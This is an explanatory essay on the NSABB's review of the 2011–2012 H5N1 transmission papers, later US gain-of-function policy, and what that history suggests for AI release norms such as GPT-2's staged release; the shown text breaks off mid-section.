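# The NSABB's review of dual-use research as a model or a warning for AI publication norms

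## What is the NSABB, and what did it decide about the H5N1 papers?

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) is a committee of outside experts that advises the United States government on biological research that someone could misuse. It became widely known in 2011, when it recommended that two journals leave out parts of two papers on H5N1 bird flu. Four months later it reversed that advice, and the journals published both papers. The episode is relevant to publication norms in AI, which are the field's shared expectations about what to publish, when, in what detail and to whom. AI developers face a similar decision whenever a finding or a model could help an attacker.

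### Origin, membership and powers

In October 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to US senators and news organisations. The government responded by spending billions of dollars on defence against bioterrorism, much of it on research into dangerous microbes, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, first published in *Nature* in May 2012. This research also produced more results that an attacker might use. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, set up a committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink to look for ways to limit that danger without hindering biology. The committee's 2004 report, usually called the Fink report, recommended a national advisory board, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) chartered the NSABB in March of that year. Miller's *New US board for biosecurity* reported at the launch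 that the government had chosen voluntary guidelines over laws with penalties. Many scientists also preferred to police themselves, and hoped to do so before anyone imposed heavier rules.

Under the original charter, described in *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research* (Shea, 2007), the health secretary appoints up to 25 voting members with expertise in biology, law, security and related fields, none of whom may be federal employees. The intelligence agencies and federal departments with an interest in the research, including Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, send non-voting members. The board advises the health secretary, the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and any other agency that funds or conducts life science research. NIH manages the board and supplies its staff. It also paid for both H5N1 projects, so the board was judging research funded by the agency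 that administered it.

The board still exists, though on a smaller scale. In September 2026 NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)* page listed five voting members and no meeting after November 2024. The board's current assignment, according to that page, covers computational biology, including how to share AI models that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen.

Epstein (2025) notes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the NSABB, an advisory board, had no legal authority to control publication of the H5N1 papers or to require changes. Its advice went to HHS, which passed it on to the authors and editors as a request they could refuse. The government can exert stronger control by classifying research. Under a 1985 presidential directive, basic research is to stay as unrestricted as possible, and the government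 is supposed to classify work when security requires control. Tu observes in *Between Publishing and Perishing?* that the board's 2011 advice fell between those two options, since it asked for the papers to be restricted but not classified. Such a restriction depends on consent, and Tu doubts that the consent was entirely free, because NIH funds so much biological research that scientists and journals may have had little leverage to refuse.

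### Dual-use research and dual-use research of concern

The board's charter defines dual-use research as biological research with a legitimate scientific purpose that someone may misuse to threaten public health or national security. Much of biology fits that description, so the board defined a narrower category, dual-use research of concern (DURC). NSABB's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012) gives the definition the board adopted in 2007, under which research is DURC if, on current understanding, one can reasonably expect it to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture, animals, the environment or materiel. The word "directly" narrows the category considerably, because almost any knowledge of a disease might indirectly help a weapons maker.

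The board thought that scientists should carry out most dual-use research of concern (DURC) and could publish it responsibly, and that only a small part would need limits on its content, timing or audience.

In 2007 the board also identified seven categories of experiment that need closer review, building on a similar list in the Fink report. They include work that makes a microbe more harmful, helps it spread, weakens the protection a vaccine gives, or changes which species it can infect. An experiment in one of these categories is not automatically DURC, but researchers and institutions should assess whether it is. When the H5N1 projects began, no federal policy required anyone to do so.

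### The 1918 influenza papers

The board received its first manuscripts in 2005, within months of its first meeting. They concerned the 1918 influenza virus, which killed millions of people. One paper, for *Science*, described a reconstruction of the virus, and a companion paper for *Nature* reported the last three of its gene sequences. The members agreed unanimously that the scientific benefit outweighed the risk of misuse. They recommended publication with an editorial on the security implications, which *Science* ran in the same issue as its paper. According to Shea, this was apparently the first time a health secretary had consulted the board about a result before publication.

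Paul Keim, the microbiologist who chaired the board during the H5N1 review, later told *Nature* that he wished the members had taken more time over the 1918 papers, which raised many of the same issues. He also had some regrets because of the effect the decision would have had on policy. By 2011, the board had cleared papers but had never recommended withholding anything.

### The 2011 recommendation

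H5N1 mainly infects birds. By early 2012 doctors had confirmed about 600 human cases, and nearly 60% of those patients had died, but the virus rarely passed from one person to another. Flu researchers wanted to know whether it could evolve in nature to spread easily between people. An NIH panel made the question a priority in 2006, and NIH later funded Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the universities of Wisconsin–Madison and Tokyo. Both did gain-of-function research, experiments that give a biological agent new or stronger properties. Each group produced a virus that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu studies. Kawaoka's virus was a hybrid of H5N1 and a milder strain, and the NSABB later voted differently on the two papers because of this difference.

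Fouchier presented his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011. In November he told *Science* that the virus was "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make" (Cohen, 2012, *Surprising Twist in Debate Over Lab-Made H5N1*). He had submitted his manuscript to *Science*, and Kawaoka had submitted his to *Nature*. According to *H5N1* (Ehrlich, 2014), an insider's account by a retired Arizona Court of Appeals judge who sat on the board, White House security staff saw the manuscripts and took their concerns to HHS, which asked the board for advice.

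Eight members received the papers on 12 October, with instructions to destroy them after review, and the rest of the board soon joined in. They deliberated for five and a half weeks, in hundreds of emails and more than 24 hours of conference calls. On 21 November they recommended redaction, meaning that the journals should publish the general finding without the methods and data that would let someone repeat the work. The board also wanted the authors to explain the purpose of the research and the safety measures around it. Approved scientists and health officials would receive the missing parts, an arrangement known as controlled access. HHS agreed and announced the advice on 20 December.

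The members explained their unanimous recommendation in *Science* the following month, in an article reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They considered the possible harm unusually large, and larger than the benefit of publishing everything. They argued for redaction because governments could act on the news that H5N1 might adapt to mammals without knowing how to repeat the experiments. They acknowledged that nobody had made such a recommendation in the life sciences before. The microbiologist Arturo Casadevall at first opposed the idea as a slippery slope, but changed his mind because the experiments looked too easy to repeat. Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher on the board, stressed that nobody can take back a published paper.

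The editors of *Science* and *Nature* agreed to consider publishing the papers without certain data, but only if flu researchers and surveillance laboratories could get the full details. The government started work on a system for sharing those details, but it wasn't ready when the board met again.

### The moratorium and the WHO meeting

On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a voluntary 60-day pause on experiments that lead to H5N1 viruses more transmissible in mammals, and on work with live viruses that already spread between ferrets. The board had instead discussed a moratorium on broadly communicating the results of such experiments. The journals separately held back the two papers.

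The World Health Organization (WHO) then brought 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February. Most were flu researchers, and some came from countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read the full and redacted versions of both papers under tight security and reached the opposite conclusion from the board. No system for controlled access existed, and they saw no way to build one quickly across so many legal systems. Some also thought redaction would hide little, since the methods were already widely used and a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing.

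The group preferred full disclosure on public health grounds, but before publication it wanted a plan for explaining the research to the public and a review of laboratory safety. It also asked the researchers to extend their pause. WHO had given the group a narrower task than the board's, asking participants to find practical answers on access to the findings and handling of the viruses, and to leave the wider social questions aside.

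Fouchier said publicly at a meeting in Washington on 29 February that his virus did not kill ferrets that caught it through the air, and that it spread less well than seasonal flu. According to reports of the Malta talk, he had said the opposite about its spread. Cohen contacted seven board members, who all said that at first sight his clarifications had not changed their views. HHS nonetheless asked the board to examine revised versions of both manuscripts.

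### The votes of March 2012

The board met at NIH on 29 and 30 March. Members had two hours to read the new manuscripts in silence, then questioned the authors and heard from flu experts, editors and security officials. All 18 voting members recommended full publication of Kawaoka's paper. They voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper, though "not as currently written". The majority wanted the paper to clarify several scientific points and leave out any further information that would help someone make a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between mammals.

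NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out the test the members applied and the reasons on each side. The board favoured unrestricted communication unless someone could directly misuse the information to create a significant near-term risk, or unless it posed a risk so great that no benefit could justify it. Everyone agreed that the manuscripts still raised dual-use concerns.

Board members disagreed most sharply over whether Fouchier's data were "immediately enabling", meaning that an attacker could soon use them. The majority thought they were not, because the virus in the paper did not appear to be both highly lethal and transmissible through the air between ferrets. The minority thought it did appear to be both, because it spread through the air and seemed as harmful as the natural strain it came from, which is known to be highly dangerous to people.

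The majority and the minority interpreted the same ferret results differently. Fouchier's virus killed ferrets only when researchers put it directly into their airways, which reassured the majority. But the natural virus behaved the same way in ferrets, as the NSABB recorded that November, so the result gave no reason to think the altered virus had become milder. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who voted against publication, made this argument, saying no data had convinced him that the altered virus was any less virulent than the parent strain. The minority had the stronger argument on this narrow question, although nobody could say how either virus would behave in people if it began to spread.

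The majority expected the findings to help health officials watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses, judge the risk from circulating strains and choose strains for vaccines. New field data had made these uses seem more plausible, though the majority conceded that the uses needed more research. The minority replied that H5N1 might evolve differently in nature than in a laboratory, and that attention to the published mutations could distract from more important ones. They added that existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread. The six did not deny that there might be benefits, but doubted that the full benefits would come soon. The majority's case was uneven because it set aside harms that were not near-term but gave weight to benefits that might be years away.

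Finally, the majority argued that other governments, including those of countries where H5N1 was killing poultry and people, might cooperate less if the United States appeared to be withholding information useful to health. Preparing for a pandemic depends on countries sharing viruses and data, and WHO's members had adopted a framework for such sharing only in 2011, after years of difficult negotiation. The minority accepted that cooperation was important in general and did not answer this argument separately, but it gave more weight to the danger of misuse. Both sides agreed that the government urgently needed a secure way to share sensitive findings, and the majority expected to see results very soon that should not be distributed widely.

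### What had changed since November

The revisions mainly changed what the manuscripts explained. CIDRAP News' *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* (2012) reported that Fouchier's revision made clear that the airborne virus had not killed ferrets, and that it used extra space from *Science* to discuss the benefits for public health. Kawaoka attributed the outcome partly to explaining better what his findings meant, in particular that viruses already circulating needed very few changes to spread between ferrets. Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute that funded both projects, had told Cohen that the revisions were far less about new data than about making sure people understood the old data.

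The board's information had changed more. Members saw unpublished field data on H5N1, some of which Fouchier added to his paper. They received a classified security briefing, heard the views of the Dutch and Japanese governments, and could question the authors directly. They also learned that controlled access would not be available in time, so in practice they had to choose between publishing Fouchier's paper in full and not publishing it at all.

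In November the members had chosen redaction as a middle course, but in March that option was no longer available. Keim and several colleagues said afterwards that they would still have preferred to publish with controlled access to some of the data, so the 12 votes do not show that the majority had come to regard redaction as a mistake. Some members also disputed how NIH had run the meeting, and Osterholm complained that the presentations favoured publication.

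### Publication

The health secretary and the NIH director, Francis Collins, accepted the board's advice in April 2012. Fouchier still faced a legal obstacle in the Netherlands, where officials told him that his findings fell under export controls and that publishing without a licence could bring up to six years in prison. He first said he would ignore the requirement, then applied for the licence and received it. According to Tu, *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in full on 2 May 2012. *Science* published Fouchier's later that year. The researchers' pause, planned for 60 days, lasted until January 2013.

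## Did the board's review work?

The review can be judged on three separate questions: whether the board assessed the danger of the H5N1 papers well, whether its advice changed what the journals printed, and whether it made people safer. The record is clearest on publication, where the board changed little. Both papers appeared with their methods and data, several months late and with more explanation of their purpose. How well the board assessed the danger depends partly on the information it received, which a member and an NIH official disputed within weeks of the vote. The effect on safety is the hardest to assess.

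### Why the absence of known misuse settles little

No one is known to have used either paper to cause harm in the 14 years since publication. This is only slight evidence that publication was safe or that the majority was right to vote for it, because biological attacks are rare whatever journals print. Suppose, for illustration, that publication created a 1% chance each year of a deliberate release. Most people would find that risk intolerable for a virus that might start a pandemic, yet there would still be an 87% chance of seeing no attack in 14 years. The danger may also grow as equipment becomes cheaper and more people learn the necessary skills.

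An attack would not show whether the review worked either, because the attacker might have obtained the same knowledge without the paper. Some flu researchers in Geneva expected redaction to hide little. If they were right, withholding the details would have delayed an attacker at most.

### The surveillance benefits

The majority expected the findings to help health officials spot dangerous changes in wild viruses. Some specialists doubted this from the start. Michael Osterholm, the public health researcher on the board, said experts at the UN Food and Agriculture Organization and elsewhere had told him that the data would not fundamentally change surveillance in affected countries without major new resources. Maher's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* cited a *Nature* analysis that reached a similar conclusion.

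The findings have since had some use. Flu laboratories compare new H5N1 sequences with lists of mutations linked to adaptation in mammals, and the ferret papers added to those lists. Scientists who help WHO choose vaccine strains argued in 2014 that gain-of-function results had informed their choices. The two papers' contribution is hard to measure because the laboratories combine genetic markers with other evidence, including direct tests of each virus.

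The outbreak in US dairy cattle was a larger test. Officials confirmed H5N1 in cows in March 2024, but genetic evidence indicates it had already been spreading among them for months. Nobody was routinely testing cattle for the virus, so knowing which mutations to look for could not have led to earlier detection. The virus also spread largely through infected udders and milking equipment, which the ferret experiments did not address. Once laboratories had samples, they checked for known markers. The virus from an infected dairy worker in Texas carried one, but virologists had identified that marker years before 2011. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) then infected ferrets with the worker's virus to see how well it spread.

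So far the benefit looks real but modest. The minority had warned that surveillance was too slow to catch a dangerous virus early, and the cattle outbreak fits that warning better than the majority's hopes. The outbreak is an incomplete test because the papers were meant to help officials anticipate a virus that spreads easily between people, and the cattle virus has not begun to do so.

### Osterholm's letter and the NIH reply

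Osterholm, who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, criticised the March 2012 meeting in a six-page letter to Amy Patterson, NIH's associate director for science policy. The letter leaked in April. He wrote that the agenda and speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred", according to *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012), a report from CIDRAP, the university centre he directs. He thought officials cared more about getting the government out of a dilemma than about weighing risks and benefits, but he did not suggest a sinister motive. Susan Ehrlich, the retired judge on the board, said the letter made "very valid points".

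CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) describes Patterson's reply point by point. She denied that NIH had sought any result beyond a rigorous discussion, and wrote that it had sent members a draft agenda on 21 March and could find no comments from Osterholm. He therefore had a chance to object, but that does not show that the speakers were balanced.

Osterholm's most serious charge was that the experts who spoke about how much skill it takes to repeat the experiments did the same kind of research as Fouchier and Kawaoka, so the board's decision would affect their own work. Their advice mattered because the vote depended on whether an attacker could soon use the data, which is partly a question of skill. Patterson answered that the board itself consisted of impartial experts, most of whom had concluded after a long discussion that the papers were not immediately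 enabling. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because impartial members may still rely on specialists for technical facts, and here the specialists had an interest in the outcome.

Osterholm and Patterson also disagreed about what had happened. He said he had recommended disinterested scientists whom NIH did not invite, and she said NIH had received no suggestions from him. He complained that nobody from frontline H5N1 surveillance had spoken, and she pointed to an official from the Department of Agriculture and to WHO's assistant director-general for health security. Her reply partly answers his complaint, since both officials represented agencies that deal with the virus.

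The classified security briefing divided them too. Osterholm called it "useless", partly because it left out the possibility that irresponsible scientists would repeat the work in laboratories without proper precautions. Patterson wrote that many members had found it "thorough and helpful" but could not discuss its contents, so outsiders cannot judge who was right.

Osterholm's point about experts with a stake in the outcome is sound, and it weakens confidence in the board's judgment on the most important question, though his letter does not establish that NIH rigged the vote.

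### The lack of a controlled-access channel

The board's original advice depended on controlled access, but before the March meeting officials concluded that this would be too difficult to set up. Maher reports that they essentially ruled out redaction, which left only full publication or none. Patterson defended this partly with the majority's argument that appearing to withhold health information could cause diplomatic problems.

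Osterholm had already objected that the decision only "kicked the can down the road". Fouchier had told the meeting about a similar result that was not in his manuscript, and Osterholm asked how the board would handle the next paper. Patterson thought Osterholm was confusing the board's narrow task with a larger problem that needed international discussion. She said the government was still working on a secure way to share sensitive findings.

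Both had a point. The board could not solve the general problem of restricted access while two journals waited for an answer. Granting access would have meant deciding who qualified, checking applicants in many countries and stopping recipients from passing the details on. An advisory committee had neither the staff nor the authority to do this in four months, so a channel for sharing the details needed to exist before the first difficult manuscript arrived.

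### The botulinum toxin paper

Redaction went more smoothly in a smaller case. In October 2013 researchers at California's public health department reported in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin, found in a patient with infant botulism. They withheld the genetic sequence because they thought that no existing antitoxin worked against the toxin. They had consulted federal agencies and planned to release the sequence once a treatment was available.

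This case was easier than the H5N1 case because the researchers themselves chose to withhold the information, the sensitive detail was easy to separate from the rest, and the condition for releasing it was clear. Also, few people outside the laboratory needed the sequence urgently.

Because the toxin's sequence was withheld, other scientists could not readily check the claim. When federal researchers studied the toxin, they found it was a hybrid of known types and that an existing antitoxin neutralised it. The sequence has since become public. The original fear was exaggerated, and secrecy probably delayed the correction.

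### Late review and the Dutch export licence

By the time the board saw the H5N1 manuscripts, the viruses existed and Fouchier had described his results at a conference. The board could do nothing about the risk of a laboratory accident during the experiments, and redaction could protect only the details. A review at the funding stage could have changed the experiments, required stronger precautions or stopped the work altogether. Late review is still useful because experiments sometimes produce dangerous results that nobody expected. But here both teams had set out to learn whether H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, so a reviewer could have foreseen the concern.

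The board's advice also had no legal force in Rotterdam. The Dutch government instead relied on European export controls, which cover technical information as well as goods. Fouchier received his export licence in April 2012, but his employer, Erasmus Medical Center, challenged the licence requirement in court.

In September 2013 a district court sided with the government. European rules exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain, but the court found that Fouchier's work had a practical aim and went beyond what others had published. An appeals court set that ruling aside in July 2015 without deciding whether the exemptions applied. It held that the centre no longer had a legal interest in the case because the government had granted the licence. The Dutch authorities therefore had a power over publication that the NSABB lacked, but they used it to permit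 the full paper, and the courts never settled how far it extends.

### The board after 2012

After the controversy, the board went almost two years without a public role. NIH lists no meeting between 27 November 2012 and 22 October 2014, though the list may leave out private sessions, since it omits the closed meeting of March 2012.

In July 2014 NIH dismissed nearly half of the board's voting members, including veterans of the H5N1 review, and described the change as normal turnover. The timing was awkward because CDC had just disclosed that its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax, and workers had found forgotten vials of smallpox on NIH's campus. Three months later the White House asked the board to advise on gain-of-function research as a whole, after many of the people who knew the subject best from the H5N1 dispute had gone.

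### From manuscripts to funding decisions

Federal policy meanwhile shifted towards upstream review, which takes place before or during the research. On 29 March 2012, the day the board began its second H5N1 meeting, the government issued its first policy on dual-use research of concern (DURC). It told agencies to check the projects they funded for DURC, using a list of 15 pathogens and toxins and seven kinds of experiment. In *Regulating Dangerous Research*, Yandell reported two further documents, issued in February 2013, that set rules for work on H5N1 and other agents. A 2014 policy required research institutions to identify DURC as well.

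In October 2014 the White House paused new funding for certain gain-of-function studies on influenza, SARS and MERS. The board held at least six meetings by May 2016 to help design a policy to replace the pause. The resulting 2017 framework required a special review before HHS funded research likely to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen, and the pause then ended.

In March 2023, the board proposed joining the separate policies and covering more pathogens, so that oversight would depend less on a fixed list. The government adopted part of this approach in May 2024. According to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), the new policy required special review of more studies but was narrower than a proposal from the previous year. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long criticised the government's rules, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that the policy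 deserved an A minus. He thought it was clearer than the old guidance but regretted that the public would not receive detailed information about the risky projects.

That policy did not last long. In May 2025 President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and called for new rules. Reason (2025) reported in September that the order's deadlines had passed without any new rules being issued.

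### The July 2026 policy

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July. It prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, defined as research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes and could also do significant harm to society. The outcomes resemble the board's 2007 list and include making an agent more harmful, easier to spread or able to infect different hosts. A footnote softens the ban by calling for the potential benefit to medical countermeasures to be weighed against the harm.

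Agencies also cannot fund life science research that involves foreign countries, institutions or people on a government list of concern. They can fund potentially threatening research in other countries with inadequate oversight, but only after assessing the threat and the institution's ability to oversee the work.

Separate rules cover research that could potentially produce one of the seven outcomes. The test is whether relevant experts would expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", so a remote technical possibility is not enough. The process works as follows:

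- The researcher decides whether a proposal may qualify and attests to that decision in writing. If it may, the researcher and a review committee at the institution prepare an initial analysis of risks and benefits.
- If an agency is considering the proposal for funding, they prepare a full assessment and a plan for keeping the work outside the prohibited category, including changes to the experiments.
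- A single independent review body for the whole government examines these documents and makes a recommendation, within 90 days where practicable. In emergencies and urgent national security cases the target is 30 days.
- The funding agency makes its decision. If it funds the project, the institution's committee checks compliance at least once a year.

This system depends heavily on researchers recognising and reporting their own risky work. As a check, the central body may audit up to 25% of the negative answers each year. A researcher whose project unexpectedly enters the prohibited category must stop and report it within 24 hours. Violators can lose current federal funding and face a ban of up to five years.

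If these rules had existed 15 years earlier, they would probably have stopped the H5N1 experiments or sent them to special review. They would also have applied to the work in Rotterdam, because NIH funded it. They do not cover privately funded research at an institution that takes no federal money, although the government encourages such institutions to follow similar procedures.

The policy does much less about publication. It suggests that journals "should consider" review procedures for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and that editors "could consider" closer scrutiny than ordinary peer review. Researchers must describe their precautions in a cover letter only if the journal asks. Institutions have a general duty to avoid releasing information that would compromise national security, but no government body is responsible for reviewing finished manuscripts. If a dangerous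 result came from a project that nobody had flagged, editors would be in much the same position as in 2011.

Purely computational research is also largely outside the rules. Scientists may build models and use them to design new biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign entity of concern. The restrictions begin when a proposal includes plans to create or modify an actual agent that meets the definitions. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor developments in AI and biology (Nextgov, *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026), but the group has no stated power to review a model or a design before release.

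Reactions to the policy were mixed. The American Society for Microbiology argued in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the policy's broad categories would impede work on infectious disease. Lipsitch, who favours stricter controls, said the policy could be anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. His uncertainty is reasonable because the policy's effect depends largely on how agencies and the review body interpret phrases such as "substantial risk".

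The review body was due by 18 October 2026, and agencies had until 17 November to issue guidance. No agency appears to have announced that the body exists. On 24 November, *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's list of regulatory changes for its researchers, still listed the policy as a future development. It said that research NIH had already flagged as potentially dangerous remained paused until the agency set its own requirements. The government has not yet shown that it can review this research.

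The NSABB has no assigned role in this system. HHS appointed a new chair, Rachel Levinson, in January 2025, according to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense (2025), but the board remains small and inactive. Its assignment on computational biology refers to the 2024 policy, which the government has replaced. The charter on its website dates from April 2024 and was due to expire after two years unless renewed.

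### The case for an independent board

Many of these problems come from the board's dependence on the agency it advises. Under the charter, an NIH employee calls or approves every meeting, approves the agenda and can adjourn the session. NIH estimates that the board costs $147,127 a year to run, excluding staff support, and needs a fifth of one employee's time. With its own staff, the board could have commissioned a technical assessment from disinterested experts in 2012. It could also have kept meeting in 2013 if it had controlled its own calendar.

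Senator Rand Paul's Risky Research Review Act, introduced in 2024 and again in 2025, would create an independent agency with binding power over federal funding for high-risk life science research. Supporters argue that an agency that promotes and pays for research should not also decide whether it is too dangerous. A statute would also be harder to replace than the successive executive policies issued since 2012. The July 2026 policy separates these roles only partly. Members of its review body must have no conflicts of interest, but the funding agencies set up the body and make the final decision on each grant.

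An independent board with binding powers could delay useful work on vaccines, and political appointees might use it against research they dislike. Disinterested experts are also scarce in a small field, since the people who best understand an experiment often do similar work. The board would still need to consult them, but it could require them to declare their interests and seek a second opinion.

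Federal law already requires the NSABB to exist, yet most of its seats are empty, so legal status alone would not be enough. A new statute would also have to guarantee appointments, a budget and the power to call meetings without a funder's permission.

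## Which lessons carry over to AI research?

The board's criteria for judging danger carry over to AI better than its methods for acting on them. Its members asked how serious the harm could be, how soon it could come, whether defences existed and how easily someone could misuse the work. AI researchers can ask the same questions about a new training method. But the board dealt with two papers, two journals and one main funder, while AI researchers often need neither a journal nor a government grant and can release code and trained models as well as papers.

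### Papers, code and trained models

Someone who reads a paper about an altered virus still needs a laboratory, materials and skill to make the virus. An AI developer can publish a similar description of a method, but can also release the code, the training data or the trained model. A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Anyone who has the weights and suitable computers can run the model without repeating the training. The nearest equivalent in biology would be handing out samples of the virus, but the NSABB reviewed only manuscripts.

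Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) point out in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that each kind of release helps different people. A new insight matters most to skilled groups that could not quite have reached it themselves. Code matters more to less skilled groups, since experts could write their own from the paper. Weights help people who cannot afford to train the model. Deciding to publish a paper therefore doesn't settle whether to release the code or the weights.

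Partial release is already common in AI. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, note that few researchers always publish a complete working system, and that their reasons for holding back are often practical or commercial. They divide decisions about release into content, timing and distribution, the same three categories that the NSABB used.

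Unlike virologists, AI developers can also keep a model's weights on their own servers and let people use it over the internet, where the developers can watch for misuse and withdraw access. These controls work only while the weights stay secure. In 2022 the company Stability AI offered hosted access to its image generator, Stable Diffusion, before releasing the weights. The weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

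### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

Shevlane and Dafoe wanted to know when publishing a result helps attackers more than defenders. They left out the other benefits of publication, such as scientific progress and economic growth, so their framework covers only part of the decision. It has four main steps:

- **Counterfactual possession.** Would attackers get the knowledge even without the paper? They might discover it themselves or learn it from other attackers. The more likely this is, the less harm publication adds.
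- **The attacker's ability to use it.** Attackers have to notice the research, understand it and obtain whatever else they need. Some defensive knowledge also helps them, as when the design of a detection system shows how to evade it.
- **The defender's gain.** A paper helps defenders if it tells them something new and they can act on it, or if it leads more people to work on a solution.
- **The fix.** Publication helps defenders much less if no good fix exists, or if one exists but is costly to spread.

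The first two steps imply that publication helps some attackers much more than others. Highly capable attackers could find the result themselves, and the least capable cannot use it. The attackers who gain most can apply the knowledge but not discover it, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone".

The framework gives different results for software flaws, pathogens and AI methods:

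| | Software flaw | Pathogen research | AI method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could attackers find it anyway? | Often, because flaws are plentiful and easier to find than scientific discoveries | Experts disagreed about this in the H5N1 case | Some states perhaps could, but few others |
| Is there a good fix? | Usually a patch, often within weeks | Sometimes, though some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against | It varies, and is harder when the misuse exploits ordinary social habits |
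| Can the fix spread? | Quickly, through automatic updates | Slowly, since someone must make and deliver each dose | Often slowly, if people must change how they behave |

Shevlane and Dafoe illustrate the problem with social habits using a real fraud in which criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. People recognise each other by voice, and nobody can patch that habit like a program. Software that detects artificial speech might help, but a company might have to monitor its calls to use it, and attackers can train their systems to evade detectors.

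They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. This is plausible for research that could be used for impersonation or propaganda, but AI research varies too much for one conclusion to cover all of it. A method for finding software flaws, for example, also helps programmers fix them.

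Software has also become a less reassuring comparison since 2020, because even fixes that spread automatically can arrive too late. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported that an AI model had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update.

### GPT-2 and its replication

The best-known early attempt to restrict a language model was OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, which could write paragraphs of coherent text. When OpenAI announced the model in February 2019, it released only the smallest of four versions, which had 124 million parameters (adjustable numbers). The company feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abusive posts. It released larger versions in May and August and the full version, with about 1.5 billion parameters, in November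 (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*).

OpenAI used the nine months to look for misuse and study the risks. It also gave four research institutions controlled access for their own studies, and arranging this took extensive negotiation with each one.

In August OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, then built and released a full-size version before OpenAI released its own. They had no previous experience in language modelling. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing and argued that a great many others could do the same. They also thought such models were the best available tool for countering machine-written text. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also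 planned to publish a replica but decided against it after talking to researchers.

When OpenAI released the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but acknowledged that it could not see every threat. As with the H5N1 papers, the absence of known misuse is weak evidence about whether the decision was right.

The replication shows that withholding weights does little to delay others when the method is public and training is cheap. It doesn't show what would happen if a developer withheld the method too. OpenAI had published a paper on GPT-2, and the students adapted code from Grover, a similar model built to study fake news. OpenAI had kept its training data private, so the students assembled a substitute and released that as well. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (April 2023) reported that people were still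 downloading the dataset nearly 500,000 times a month.

### The four attributes

In November 2012 the NSABB listed four attributes of H5N1 research that may call for restricted communication:

- The research produces a virus that spreads more easily, causes worse disease or is otherwise more dangerous, and that could do substantial harm to populations of people or animals.
- The harm could occur in the near term.
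- Countermeasures are unavailable, limited or vulnerable.
- Misuse would require little or no further information, and the necessary skills, technology and materials are easy to obtain.

A study need not have all four. The board said one could be decisive, for example if the possible harm was so great that its timing mattered less.

A hypothetical paper can illustrate how the attributes work for AI. Researchers at a company have found a training method that cuts from $20 million to $2 million the cost of building a model that can disable hospital computer networks. They want to publish the method and are deciding whether to release their code and a trained model too.

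The possible harm is serious, because patients may die when a hospital loses its computers. But the researchers would have to judge whether success in a test predicts success against real hospitals, much as the board had to judge what results in ferrets implied for people. The board's wording also fits poorly, because the method makes an existing danger cheaper rather than creating a worse one. A reviewer who applied that wording literally might miss the importance of the lower cost. If five hostile groups can spend $20 million and 50 can spend $2 million, cutting the cost from the first figure to the second lets ten times as many afford such a model.

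The timing is easier to judge. If training takes two months on rented computers, an attacker could act within a year, which is near-term on any reasonable reading. Countermeasures again require judgement. Hospitals can update their software and keep backups, but some will be slow to do so, and the board did not say how limited a defence must be.

How easy misuse would be depends on what the company releases. A reader of the paper would still need $2 million, skilled engineers and suitable data, which a large criminal group, but not most individuals, might be able to obtain. Someone who downloaded the trained model would need much less. The four attributes therefore give a strong reason to withhold the model but do not settle whether to publish the paper.

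They also leave out benefits, which the board weighed separately. If the same method made every kind of model ten times cheaper to train, withholding it would slow medical research and deprive hospitals of cheaper tools for finding their own weaknesses. The board had no formula for weighing benefits against risks and acknowledged that such assessments depend on "informed but subjective judgments".

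### How much time withholding buys

Withholding a method delays attackers only until they can get it elsewhere. If a company withholds a result for *W* days, and someone else would rediscover and release it after *R* days, the delay is whichever number is smaller. With illustrative numbers:
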